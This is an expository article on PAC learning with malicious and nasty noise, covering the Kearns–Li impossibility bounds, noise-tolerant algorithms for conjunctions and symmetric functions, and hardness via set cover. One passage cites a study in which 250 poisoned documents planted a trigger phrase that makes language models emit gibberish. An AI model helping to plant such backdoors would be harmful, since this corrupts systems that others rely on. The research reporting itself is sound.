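# PAC learning with malicious noise and nasty noise

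## Learning from examples when some are corrupted

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of how an algorithm can infer an unknown rule from random labelled examples. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, and computational learning theory, the study of what algorithms can learn from limited data in limited time, developed around it. The original model assumes that every example is correct. Valiant dropped that assumption a year later by letting an adversary replace a random share of the examples with anything, which is called malicious noise. Nasty noise, introduced in 1999, lets the adversary see the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that both models are relevant to data poisoning, the planting of bad examples in a machine-learning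 system's training data.

### Learning from clean examples

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, explain the model with a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller, so each traveller becomes a labelled example, which records their visible attributes and whether they are a smuggler. The official must then choose a rule. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no attributes and the true rule is a conjunction, an AND of some attributes or their negations, such as "nervous and not carrying a camera".

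The true rule is called the target, and the concept class is the set of all conjunctions, which the learner knows to contain the target. Travellers arrive independently from a probability distribution D that the learner does not know. The learner outputs a rule called its hypothesis, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh traveller from D. Angluin and Laird's official accepts a rule that is right at least 80 percent of the time, so the permitted error ε is 0.2. The official also wants to be 98 percent sure that one training period yields such a rule, so the permitted probability of failure δ is 0.02.

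Every learner needs these two allowances, because some kinds of traveller are so rare that the training period will miss them, and there is always a small chance that the whole sample is unrepresentative. A small δ is easy to achieve, though. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes the usual method, which is to run the learner about log(1/δ) times on fresh data, test the resulting hypotheses on a few more examples, and keep the best.

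A very simple algorithm works for conjunctions. With d attributes there are 2d literals, each an attribute or its negation. The algorithm starts with the conjunction of all 2d literals, which contradicts itself and accepts no example. For each positive example, it then deletes every literal that is false for that example. With four attributes, given the positive example 1100, it deletes "not x₁", "not x₂", "x₃" and "x₄". The target's literals are true for every positive example, so the algorithm never deletes them, and the final conjunction agrees with the entire sample.

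Agreement with the sample is worth something only if the sample is large enough. For a finite set H of possible hypotheses,

m = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples suffice, whatever the target and whatever D, for any learner that outputs a member of H consistent with all of them. There are 3^d conjunctions, since each attribute can appear plain, negated or not at all. With ten attributes and the official's ε and δ, the formula gives 75 travellers. With twenty attributes it gives 130, although the number of candidate rules has grown by a factor of 59,049.

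The formula gives no useful bound for an infinite class, such as the intervals on a line. For such classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces ln |H|. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. Halfspaces, which label a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on, have VC dimension d + 1 in d dimensions. A consistent learner needs at most on the order of (1/ε)(VC · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) examples. If computing time is unlimited, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Blanc and colleagues note that the same condition determines learnability under malicious and nasty noise, where the achievable error is then proportional to the noise rate.

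*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) required a learner's running time to grow only polynomially in the number of variables, the size of the target and a parameter h, whose inverse served as both ε and δ. Later authors treat ε and δ as separate parameters and call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ (often in log(1/δ) rather than 1/δ).

A learner can have enough data and still need too much computing time. Polynomially many examples are enough to learn any Boolean circuit of polynomial size, as Servedio remarks, but finding a circuit that fits them may be computationally infeasible. Valiant saw this obstacle in cryptography, where a good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but anyone who could learn its encoding function from examples would have broken it. So at every noise rate, we need to determine whether any learner can succeed and whether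 an efficient one can.

### When no rule fits the sample

Angluin and Laird observe that a single false example can leave no rule in the class consistent with the sample, so a learner that requires perfect agreement has nothing to output. The elimination algorithm for conjunctions does worse, because it still outputs a rule, which may be wrong. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, consider a target that contains at least one plain attribute. The example in which every attribute is 0 is then negative. If it arrives with a positive label, the algorithm deletes all the plain attributes and never restores them.

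The standard fix is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which outputs the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest received examples. Older papers call this minimizing disagreements. ERM finds a consistent rule when the data is clean and still returns a rule when some examples are corrupted. One bad example can change each rule's count of disagreements by at most one, so no single example can ruin the result. However, Angluin and Laird gave evidence that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general. For many classes, ERM is therefore a benchmark for what a learner could do with unlimited time rather than a practical algorithm.

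### Malicious noise

*Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) models worst-case corruption. Each time the learner requests an example, with probability 1 − η it receives a clean one, which is a point drawn from D with the target's label. With probability η, an adversary instead supplies any point with any label, and the learner is not told that the example is corrupted. This random choice is made independently for each example, so in a sample of m the adversary controls about ηm examples, selected at random.

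In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, journal version 1993), Kearns and Li also give the adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the target, D, η and the learning algorithm's current internal state. The adversary cannot predict the learner's coin tosses or the clean points still to come, but Kearns and Li add that their results hold even without this restriction, when the adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the finished sample. The learner is given at most an upper bound on η. Its examples are also no longer independent, because the adversary can choose each bad one based on everything that came before.

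At the customs post, a noise rate of even 1 percent gives a probability of about 53 percent that at least one of 75 travellers is a corrupted example, and one is enough to ruin the hypothesis. The adversary knows the target, so it invents a traveller who violates every literal in it and labels this traveller a smuggler. The learner then deletes all of those literals from its hypothesis, which leaves the official with a rule made of irrelevant attributes or an empty rule that flags everybody.

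Success still means low error on clean data. The official's rule has to be right about real travellers, who come from D and whose true status the target determines. Its accuracy on the adversary's examples does not matter, and Kearns and Li say explicitly that they do not require the learner to fit the noise. ERM, however, minimizes disagreement with a partly corrupted sample, while its hypothesis is judged on clean data.

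This adversarial model follows from Valiant's premises, as Kearns and Li set them out. PAC learning requires a learner to cope with every distribution D, so it would be strange to assume that errors take a convenient form. Real errors often don't. For example, a teacher is occasionally wrong, or a faulty transmission line garbles a whole run of examples in one burst. A guarantee against an all-knowing adversary covers these cases without the need to model them.

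This generality lowers the noise rate that a learner can tolerate. Valiant raised the possibility that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates", and his algorithm for conjunctions under malicious noise tolerated only low rates.

### Random classification noise and agnostic noise

Two other noise models corrupt only the labels. Random classification noise flips labels at random, while agnostic noise lets an adversary choose which labels to flip. Under malicious noise, a coin flip determines whether each example is corrupted, and the adversary chooses both the point and the label of every corrupted example.

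Angluin and Laird introduced random classification noise in 1988. Each label flips independently with probability η, which has to be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels are coin tosses and carry no information. Take a hypothesis whose error on clean data is e. It disagrees with a noisy example either when the hypothesis is wrong and the label is right, or when the hypothesis is right and the label is wrong. The probability of disagreement is therefore

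e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η).

The target has e = 0 and disagrees with the labels at rate η, the lowest possible. Every hypothesis with error above ε disagrees with them more often than the target does, by more than ε(1 − 2η). If 30 percent of the labels are wrong and ε is 0.2, the gap is more than 8 percentage points, which a large enough sample will reveal. ERM therefore succeeds at every noise rate below 1/2 and can reach any ε above zero if the sample is large enough.

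This argument fails for malicious noise. The adversary can use all its examples to make one particular wrong rule look good, and a larger sample only gives it more examples to use. It can also use points that D never produces. Under random classification noise, the all-zeros traveller does harm only if such travellers turn up reasonably often, but a malicious adversary can make them up.

Efficient algorithms can often tolerate random label flips as well. Kearns and Vazirani present a general method in which the learner relies on estimated probabilities rather than individual examples. For instance, it may estimate how often a given literal is false in a positive example. Random flips distort these estimates by a known formula, which the learner can invert. The method works for conjunctions and most other classes with efficient PAC algorithms. Parity functions, which indicate whether the number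 of 1s in some subset of the attributes is odd, are the well-known exception. They are easy to learn from clean data, but nobody has found an efficient algorithm for learning them under random classification noise.

In the agnostic model, as Servedio describes it, the examples are drawn independently from an arbitrary joint distribution over points and labels, so there may be no true rule behind them. The learner must predict almost as well as the best rule in the class. If OPT is the smallest rate at which any rule in the class disagrees with the labels, the learner's rate may be at most OPT + ξ, where ξ is the excess error. One can think of an adversary as having flipped a fraction OPT of the labels.

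An agnostic learner's error is measured against the labels it receives, including corrupted ones, so comparing its guarantee with one for malicious noise requires a small conversion. Suppose the adversary has flipped a fraction η of the target's labels. OPT is then at most η, and the learner disagrees with the received labels at a rate of at most η + ξ. Since those labels differ from the true ones at rate η, the learner's error on clean data is at most 2η + ξ.

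Learning efficiently is difficult even when the adversary cannot alter the points. An efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions would yield an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions, and whether such a PAC learner exists has been an open problem since Valiant's first paper.

### Every distribution, or one known distribution

So far the learner has had to succeed for every D, which is called distribution-free or distribution-independent learning. In fixed-distribution learning, the learner knows D and has to succeed only on that distribution, typically the uniform distribution over bit strings or a Gaussian in d dimensions. Servedio grants that assuming a known D arguably runs against the spirit of Valiant's model, in which D represents an environment that may be arbitrarily complex.

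Assuming a particular distribution, such as the uniform one, makes many learning problems far easier. Under the uniform distribution, a conjunction of t literals is true with probability 2^(−t), so a learner of DNF formulas can ignore long conjunctions because they are rarely true. Formulas of polynomial size can then be learned in time d^O(log(d/ε)), which is only slightly more than polynomial. An arbitrary distribution may put most of its weight on points that satisfy one very long conjunction, so the learner can no longer ignore it. The best distribution-free algorithm in Servedio's survey takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of d.

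A learner that knows D also knows what clean points look like, so it can discard a dense cluster where one would be very unlikely under D. A distribution-free learner cannot safely do this, since D may be concentrated on exactly that cluster. Servedio reports that researchers have found algorithms for halfspaces that withstand comparatively high rates of malicious noise under uniform or log-concave distributions (a family that includes the Gaussian), while distribution-free learners have seldom improved on a generic method from Kearns and Li's paper. Impossibility proofs are also easier in the distribution-free setting, because the prover can choose D as well as the adversary's strategy when constructing a case in which all learners fail.

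## The Kearns–Li limit on tolerable malicious noise

Kearns and Li proved a limit on malicious noise using two rules that disagree about one kind of example. Suppose a learner must reach an error below ε on every distribution, and its hypotheses are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same point the same label. Then the noise rate must be below ε/(1 + ε), no matter how many examples the learner draws or how long it computes. For small ε, this limit is only slightly less than ε. A learner that must be 90 percent accurate can therefore tolerate a noise rate of about 9 percent at most.

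### Two targets that produce the same data

The proof is simplest when all clean examples come from a single distribution D, as at the customs post. Suppose the official knows that the true rule is either "nervous" or "carrying a camera", and that only two kinds of traveller arrive. With probability ε the traveller is of kind u, nervous with no camera. Otherwise the traveller is of kind x, calm with no camera. Both rules clear x, but only the "nervous" rule classifies u as a smuggler.

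Whenever the adversary controls an example, it shows u with the wrong label. The official then receives each kind of record with the following probabilities:

| Record | True rule is "nervous" | True rule is "carrying a camera" |
|---|---|---|
| u, smuggler | (1 − η)ε | η |
| u, innocent | η | (1 − η)ε |
| x, innocent | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |

The two columns are identical when η = (1 − η)ε, which rearranges to η = ε/(1 + ε). At that noise rate, the records have the same distribution whichever rule is true, so any learner calls u a smuggler with the same probability q in both cases. To keep its error below ε, the learner must call u a smuggler if the true rule is "nervous" and must not if the true rule is "carrying a camera". Its chance of success is therefore at most q in the first case and at most 1 − q in the second. These can't both exceed 1/2, so no learner can guarantee a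 failure probability δ below 1/2.

With ε = 0.1, the critical noise rate is 1/11. In a sample of 1,100 examples, the adversary supplies 100 on average, all showing u with the false label. Of the 1,000 clean examples, 900 show x and 100 show u with the true label. The official therefore has 200 records of nervous travellers without cameras, half of them labelled "smuggler". Ten times as much data would give 1,000 such records with each label.

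Knowing D doesn't help. An official who knew that only a tenth of travellers are nervous would expect about 110 of them in the sample and would see 200. The official could infer from this surplus that an adversary is present, but not which labels are false. The adversary also needs hardly any of the powers Kearns and Li grant it. It ignores the learner's internal state, computes nothing, and shows the same example every time.

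Random classification noise at the same rate would be harmless here, because it would flip about 10 of the 110 labels on u and a majority vote would recover the correct label. The malicious adversary also corrupts an eleventh of the sample, but it concentrates the corrupted examples on u, so they make up half of the examples at u.

This strategy can fail at noise rates above ε/(1 + ε). With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the false label on u would appear more than twice as often as the true one, so a learner that knew the noise rate could choose the less frequent label. Kearns and Li avoid this by having the adversary imitate a lower noise rate. Each time the adversary controls an example, it lies with a fixed probability and otherwise draws an honest example from D. Here it lies with probability 5/11, which lowers the effective noise rate to 1/11 and makes the two cases indistinguishable again.

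This bound, as stated, holds only for deterministic hypotheses. Kearns and Li remark that all their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins, but a hypothesis that labels u by a fair coin toss has error ε/2 under either rule. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that allowing coin tosses halves the smallest achievable error for every concept class.

The bound also implies a minimum error for a given noise rate. If D gives u the probability η/(1 − η), the two cases are again identical, so a deterministic learner cannot guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). This minimum is just over 1 percent at a noise rate of 1 percent, about 11 percent at a rate of 10 percent, and 25 percent at a rate of 20 percent. At a noise rate of one third, it reaches 50 percent, and the learner's guarantee is no better than guessing.

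### The original proof

Kearns and Li's own proof looks different because their learner can choose between two sources of data, one for positive examples and one for negative examples. Each source has its own distribution, and the adversary takes over each request with probability η. The hypothesis must have error below ε on the positive examples and, separately, on the negative ones. Since the source determines the label, the adversary can mislabel a point only by returning a negative point when the learner requests a positive one, or vice versa.

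This version of the argument needs four points. At the customs post, u is still the nervous traveller without a camera and x the calm one without a camera. The new points are v, who is nervous and has a camera, and w, who is calm and has one. If the true rule is "nervous", the clean positive examples are u with probability ε and v otherwise, and the clean negative examples are w with probability ε and x otherwise. The adversary inserts w into the positive source and u into the negative source. If the true rule is "carrying a camera", u and w swap roles throughout. Each source then produces the same data under either rule, and the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε), as before.

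Kearns and Li call a concept class distinct if it contains two rules that can be separated by four such points, and every class they study is distinct. The proof with a single source covers a few more classes, since it needs only one point on which the rules disagree and one on which they agree. One example is the class of rules "at least a" on a line, for different values of a. Of any two such rules, one accepts everything the other accepts, so no point can serve as w. The class is therefore not distinct, but the limit still applies to it.

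Kearns and Li named their technique the method of induced distributions. An induced distribution is the distribution of examples the learner receives, which depends on both the clean distribution and the adversary's behaviour. The prover chooses two or more targets, each of which would be a bad hypothesis if another were true, and gives each target its own clean distributions and its own adversary. If all the induced distributions are identical, the learner can only guess which target is true.

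### A matching guarantee

No learner can do better than this limit, but learners with enough computing time can come within a constant factor of it. Kearns and Li prove that when η is below ε/4 and the sample is large enough, with high probability any rule from a finite set H that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of the received examples has error below ε.

Take the official with ten attributes, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, and suppose the noise rate is below 5 percent. The result of Kearns and Li calls for 1,871 records, and the official may then choose any conjunction that disagrees with at most 10 percent of them, which is 187. (In the original model, the learner draws this many from each source, but the calculation for a single source is the same.)

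The true rule disagrees only with corrupted records, so on average it has fewer than 94 disagreements and should pass easily. A bad rule, with error of at least ε, disagrees with each clean example with probability at least ε. In the worst case it agrees with everything the adversary supplies. Its probability of disagreeing with a received example is then still at least

(1 − η)ε > 3ε/4,

which amounts to more than 280 disagreements on average. To pass, the bad rule would have to be lucky enough to get at least a third fewer disagreements than that.

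The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for counts of independent random events, limits the probability of such luck. If the expected number of events is μ, the probability that at most (1 − a)μ occur is at most exp(−a²μ/2). Here μ is at least 3εm/4 for a sample of size m, and a is 1/3, so a particular bad rule passes with probability at most exp(−εm/24). The adversary cannot increase this probability by adapting to earlier examples, because the calculation already assumes that every corrupted example favours the bad rule.

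There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them passes is at most |H| · exp(−εm/24). Requiring this to be no more than δ/2 gives

m ≥ (24/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(2/δ)).

The other δ/2 covers the possibility that the true rule fails the test. This would take at least twice the expected number of corrupted examples. By the Chernoff bound, that is even less likely at this sample size than a bad rule passing.

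The official needed 75 records when the data was clean, so protecting against noise takes about 25 times as many. But the sample size still grows in the same way with 1/ε and ln |H|.

There is a gap between the 5 percent noise rate in this guarantee and the impossibility bound, which for ε = 0.2 is 16.7 percent. A larger sample can close it. In a very large sample, the true rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of the examples, so the rule found by ERM does too. If that rule has error e, its disagreements with clean examples alone make up a fraction (1 − η)e of the sample. Therefore (1 − η)e ≤ η, and

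e ≤ η/(1 − η),

which is exactly the error that the adversary can force. The bound is approximate for a finite sample, and Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999), proved that the number of examples must grow steeply as the learner approaches the limit.

Both arguments are about data, not computing time. With 100 attributes, searching every conjunction for one that nearly fits would mean testing 3^100 rules.

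### Learning from positive examples alone

The elimination algorithm for conjunctions and several other early PAC algorithms use only positive examples. Such learners are useful when negative examples are rare but the hypothesis must still classify them correctly. Kearns and Li apply the method of induced distributions to many targets instead of two to show that such learners tolerate much less noise.

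Suppose the true rule checks just one of the official's ten attributes, so there are ten candidate rules. Let traveller uᵢ have every attribute except the i-th, and let v have all ten. Rule j checks only attribute j, so it accepts v and every uᵢ except uⱼ. If rule j is the true one, let a real smuggler be v with probability 1 − ε and each uᵢ other than uⱼ with probability ε/9, and let every innocent traveller be uⱼ. Whenever the adversary controls a request for a positive example, it returns uⱼ.

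All ten rules produce the same data when

η = (1 − η) · ε/9,

which is slightly below ε/9. At that noise rate, each of the ten near-complete travellers turns up equally often as an apparent smuggler. The official can't reject all of them, because the hypothesis would then miss a fraction ε of the real smugglers. So it has to accept at least one, without any clue as to which of them is the innocent one. If it accepts uⱼ, it is wrong about every innocent traveller.

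The general result covers classes that contain t rules arranged in this way, which Kearns and Li call positive t-splittable. If δ is less than 1/t, a learner that sees only positive examples can succeed on such a class only if the noise rate is below ε/(t − 1). The condition on δ is needed because the learner could otherwise accept one of the t travellers at random and reject the rest, which fails only if it picks the innocent one, with probability 1/t. With ten attributes and δ = 0.02, that probability is greater than δ, so the official can't use this strategy.

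For conjunctions, t can be as large as the number of attributes d, so the limit is ε/(d − 1). With ε = 0.2, this is about 2.2 percent for ten attributes and 0.2 percent for a hundred. The limit is the same for symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how many attributes are present. For ORs of conjunctions with at most k literals each, the limit is proportional to ε/dᵏ.

A learner that also sees negative examples avoids this loss. In the construction above, the honest negative examples are all uⱼ, so the learner can find the answer from the most common negative example. Kearns and Li's guarantee for rules that nearly fit both kinds of example holds at any noise rate below ε/4, regardless of d. With enough records and computing time, the official with a hundred attributes could then tolerate nearly 5 percent noise.

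The bound of ε/(t − 1) for learning from positive examples alone also applies to random classification noise. Since uⱼ is the only negative example ever drawn, the adversary's corrupted examples are exactly what random noise would produce by labelling negative examples as positive. With both positive and negative examples, however, ERM tolerates any rate of random classification noise below 1/2.

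### Average error and attacks on chosen inputs

The general limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies to learners that must handle every distribution, and its proof chooses a distribution that puts probability ε on a single point. If D spreads that probability over many points, a deterministic hypothesis can label half of them one way and half the other, so its error is close to ε/2 whichever of the two targets is correct. Blanc shows more generally that when no single point has much probability, a deterministic learner can do about as well as a randomized one. The limit also doesn't apply under assumptions that prevent two plausible targets from disagreeing so much, as some do for halfspaces whose clean examples keep a margin from the boundary.

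Error in this model is also an average over D. A rule that is 90 percent accurate can still be wrong about every traveller of one kind, if that kind makes up at most a tenth of all travellers. The adversary needs far less noise to make the correct label of a rarer kind impossible to determine. If the kind has probability p, the same two-rule argument works at a noise rate of p/(1 + p), so one corrupted example in about ten thousand is enough for travellers who make up 0.01 percent of the total. If the chosen input never appears in clean data, any labels the learner sees for it come from the adversary.

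Attacks on language models can exploit inputs of this kind. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

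## Early efficient algorithms and their noise rates

Kearns and Li's guarantee of tolerating a noise rate of nearly ε/4 assumes unlimited computing time. The first polynomial-time algorithms tolerated far lower noise rates, mainly because their tolerance shrank as the number of attributes d grew. Much of the work up to the mid-1990s went into reducing this dependence on d.

### Counting before deleting

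In 1985, Valiant gave a noise-tolerant version of the elimination algorithm for conjunctions. It still uses only positive examples, but it deletes a literal only when enough of them contradict it. With constants chosen for convenience, it deletes any literal that is false in more than a fraction ε/(2d) of the positive examples.

A literal of the target is false in a positive example only if that example is corrupted. If η is at most ε/(4d), the fraction of examples where this happens is on average at most half the threshold, so with a large enough sample the algorithm keeps every literal of the target. The hypothesis then rejects everything the target rejects, so it makes no mistakes on negative examples.

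It may also keep some irrelevant literals, which can make it reject real smugglers. But every record contradicts either "camera" or "no camera", so it keeps at most one literal from each such pair, and at most d literals in total. Each is false in at most a fraction ε/(2d) of the positive examples, so together they reject at most a fraction ε/2 of them. By Kearns and Li's result on rules that nearly fit, the error on real smugglers is then below ε.

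For ε = 0.2, these constants allow a noise rate of 0.5 percent with ten attributes and 0.05 percent with a hundred. The learner doesn't know which literal the adversary will attack, so it must divide its allowance of ε/2 among all d literals. The resulting rate is Ω(ε/d), meaning at least a constant times ε/d. Since no learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate a noise rate of ε/(d − 1), Valiant's algorithm is optimal among such learners up to a constant factor. His similar algorithm for ORs of two-literal conjunctions uses only negative examples and tolerates a rate of order ε/d², which is also optimal for learners of that kind.

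### A majority vote for each count

For symmetric functions, Kearns and Li removed the dependence on d. A symmetric function depends only on how many attributes are present, so at the customs post it might flag anyone with three to five of the ten. Their algorithm requests m positive and m negative examples. For each number from 0 to d, it counts the positive and negative examples with that many attributes. The hypothesis gives each number the label that is more common among those examples.

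Suppose that 60 travellers with exactly four attributes appear among the positive examples and 9 among the negative ones. The true rule gives all 69 the same label. If that label is "smuggler", the 9 negative records are corrupted, and if it is "innocent", the 60 positive records are. The algorithm chooses the majority label, "smuggler", so its hypothesis disagrees with 9 records, and at least 9 of the 69 are corrupted in either case. The same holds for every other number of attributes, so the hypothesis never disagrees with more records than the adversary has corrupted.

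If η is at most ε/8, the adversary corrupts on average no more than εm/4 of the 2m records, and with high probability no more than εm/2. Even if the hypothesis disagrees with that many records and all of them are positive examples, it still fits all but a fraction ε/2 of the positive examples. The same is true of the negative examples, so its error is below ε. With ε = 0.2, the algorithm tolerates 2.5 percent noise regardless of the number of attributes. The tolerated noise rate is Ω(ε), the best possible order given the general limit of ε/(1 + ε). The sample size grows like (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which is also the best possible order for clean data.

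The majority votes amount to empirical risk minimization, which is easy here because the class splits into d + 1 independent decisions, one for each possible number of true attributes. Kearns and Li note that the method works for any class of Boolean rules that are constant on each of a small number of groups of inputs. Conjunctions don't split up like this, because whether a literal is worth adding depends on which others are already in the rule.

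### Rerunning a learner until its sample is clean

Kearns and Li also showed how to make any efficient noise-free learner tolerate some malicious noise without modifying it. Let s be the number of examples the learner needs to reach error ε/8 with probability at least 1/2. A batch of s noisy examples contains no corrupted ones with probability (1 − η)^s. When η is ln(s)/s, this probability is roughly 1/s, so a learner that keeps drawing batches will eventually get a clean one.

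With s = 100, the rate ln(s)/s is 4.6 percent. A batch then contains between four and five corrupted examples on average, but about 0.9 percent of batches contain none. The learner succeeds on at least half of these clean batches, so about 1,100 runs give a 99.3 percent chance of at least one success. Kearns and Li use the cruder bound 1/s² for the probability of a clean batch, which would require 100,000 runs, but the number of runs is still polynomial in s. At a noise rate of 10 percent, only one batch in 38,000 would be clean.

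The learner can't tell which batch was clean, so it tests all the hypotheses on fresh noisy examples and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. A hypothesis from a successful run disagrees with at most about a fraction ε/8 + η of the test examples, while one with error of at least ε disagrees with at least a fraction (1 − η)ε. Kearns and Li's proof therefore also requires η to be at most ε/8, which keeps the first fraction below ε/4 and the second above 3ε/4.

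This second condition can be the stricter one. With s = 100, tolerating 4.6 percent noise requires an ε of at least 0.37, which is not much better than guessing. If ε is 0.2, the guarantee covers at most 2.5 percent noise, however few examples the original learner needs.

For conjunctions of ten attributes with ε = 0.2, the sample-size formula for clean data gives s = 467, and ln(s)/s is 1.3 percent. With a hundred attributes, it is 0.19 percent. Both figures are higher than those for Valiant's algorithm, but in the ten-attribute case the official would need about 4,900 runs and 2.3 million records to be equally sure of success.

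In general, a learner whose sample size is optimal for clean data can tolerate a noise rate of order (ε/VC) · log(VC/ε) after this conversion. For conjunctions, this is Valiant's rate multiplied by a logarithmic factor, and for large d it exceeds the rate any learner can tolerate from positive examples alone. The argument requires that the examples the adversary controls be selected at random, so it needs modification for nasty noise.

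### Conjunctions with few relevant attributes

Often only a few of the recorded attributes matter. Kearns and Li designed an algorithm for targets with at most k literals, where k is much smaller than d. It treats learning as a covering problem, and the noise rate it tolerates depends mainly on k.

A conjunction rejects a traveller if at least one of its literals is false for that traveller. A literal "covers" the negative examples for which it is false. The learner aims for a set of literals that together cover a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the negative examples, rather than all of them, because some may be corrupted. Each literal also has a weight, the fraction of positive examples it would wrongly reject.

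Suppose the official has 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive examples and ε is 0.2, so the rule must reject 900 of the negative ones. Requiring "nervous" would reject 700 negative examples and 4 positive ones, while requiring "wearing a hat" would reject 800 negative examples and 400 positive ones. At each step, the greedy algorithm picks the literal that rejects the fewest positive examples per newly rejected negative example, so it starts with "nervous". In this ratio, it counts only as many negative examples as it still needs to reject, which is now 200. If "no camera" rejects 290 of the remaining 300 negative examples and 3 positive ones, the algorithm adds it and stops.

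For m negative examples, Kearns and Li prove that the greedy choice costs at most 2H(m) + 3 times as much as the cheapest one, where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m is roughly ln m. The target's own literals are cheap, because each of them rejects a positive example only if that example is corrupted. Together they cost at most about kη, so the greedy conjunction costs at most on the order of kη · log m. This must stay below ε/2, and the necessary m grows like (k log d)/ε. The algorithm therefore tolerates a noise rate of order

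ε / (k · log((k log d)/ε)).

The total number of attributes now appears only inside a double logarithm. If √d of the d attributes matter, the tolerated noise rate is of order ε/(√d · log(d/ε)), whereas rerunning the ordinary learner for conjunctions gives (ε/d) · log(d/ε). The noise rate for Valiant's algorithm does not improve when k is small, because the limit for learning from positive examples alone holds even for targets with a single literal.

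### Why conjunctions do not reach the optimal rate

If every attribute may be relevant, exhaustive search still tolerates a noise rate nearly d times higher than these methods do. Kearns and Li gave a reason to expect some gap. They reversed the covering argument to show that an efficient learner for conjunctions that tolerates a nearly optimal noise rate would also solve set cover better than any known algorithm.

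In the set cover problem, each set has a price, and the goal is to buy the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every element. For instance, a customs post might need interpreters for a list of languages. Each interpreter speaks some of the languages and has a wage, and the post must cover all the languages for the lowest total wage.

The corresponding learning problem has one attribute per interpreter. Each language has a negative example, in which an interpreter's attribute is 0 if that interpreter speaks the language and 1 otherwise. A conjunction of attributes rejects this example exactly when at least one of the corresponding interpreters speaks the language, so it rejects all the negative examples exactly when the team covers all the languages. Each interpreter has a positive example, in which only that interpreter's attribute is 0, and it appears with probability proportional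 to the interpreter's wage. In the remaining positive examples, every attribute is 1. The fraction of positive examples that a conjunction rejects is then proportional to the team's total wage.

The cheapest team is the target. The few positive examples it rejects count as corrupted, so a low wage bill means a low noise rate. Suppose an efficient learner tolerates a noise rate of ε/r(d) and always outputs a conjunction. If ε is less than one over the number of languages, the conjunction must reject every negative example. Trying smaller and smaller values of ε until the noise rate is the most the learner can tolerate yields a team that costs at most 2r(d) times the minimum.

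When Kearns and Li wrote, the best known method for set cover was a greedy algorithm that finds a cover whose cost can exceed the minimum by a logarithmic factor. A learner for which r(d) grew much more slowly than log d would have been a breakthrough, but nobody had shown that one was impossible. In *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, Dinur and Steurer (2013) proved that for n elements and any constant c > 0, approximating set cover within a factor of (1 − c) ln n is NP-hard, so the greedy algorithm is essentially the best possible. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021) gives this as the current result.

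Here n is the number of languages and d is the number of interpreters. In the hard instances each is at most a fixed power of the other, so replacing log n with log d changes the bound only by a constant factor. So unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm, no efficient learner that outputs conjunctions can tolerate a noise rate of higher order than ε/log d at every accuracy ε.

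A different hardness result applies even when the learner needs only low accuracy. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that, for any constant c > 0, it is NP-hard to find even a halfspace that correctly labels a fraction 1/2 + c of the examples when some conjunction correctly labels a fraction 1 − c.

Malicious noise at rate c can produce such data if the adversary supplies the examples that the conjunction gets wrong. A learner that reached error 1/4 despite this noise would label at least (3/4)(1 − c) of the examples correctly, which is more than 1/2 + c when c is below 1/7. So, under the same complexity assumption, no efficient learner that outputs conjunctions or halfspaces can tolerate a fixed noise rate for all d, however small the rate. Neither result rules out an efficient learner that outputs some other kind of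 rule.

Kearns and Li's reduction also applies to any class in general. An efficient algorithm that finds a rule with at most about r times the minimum number of disagreements gives a learner that tolerates a noise rate of ε/(8r). Conversely, an efficient learner that tolerates a noise rate of ε/r and outputs rules from the class gives an algorithm that approximates the minimum number of disagreements within a factor of 2r. Up to constants, learning under malicious noise with rules from the class is therefore computationally equivalent to approximate ERM.

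### Learning from estimated averages

Estimating probabilities, which helps learners cope with random label flips, also offers some protection against an adversary. Kearns turned this idea into a model, first presented in 1993 and published in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (1998). The learner submits a yes-or-no property of labelled examples, such as "has a camera and is a smuggler", and a tolerance α. It receives the probability of that property under clean data, accurate to within α, and has no other access to the labels. Corrupting a fraction η of a sample changes the frequency of any property by at most η, so a learner can estimate the answers from a maliciously corrupted sample as long as η is well below α. Aslam (1995), in *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching*, credits this simulation to Scott Decatur.

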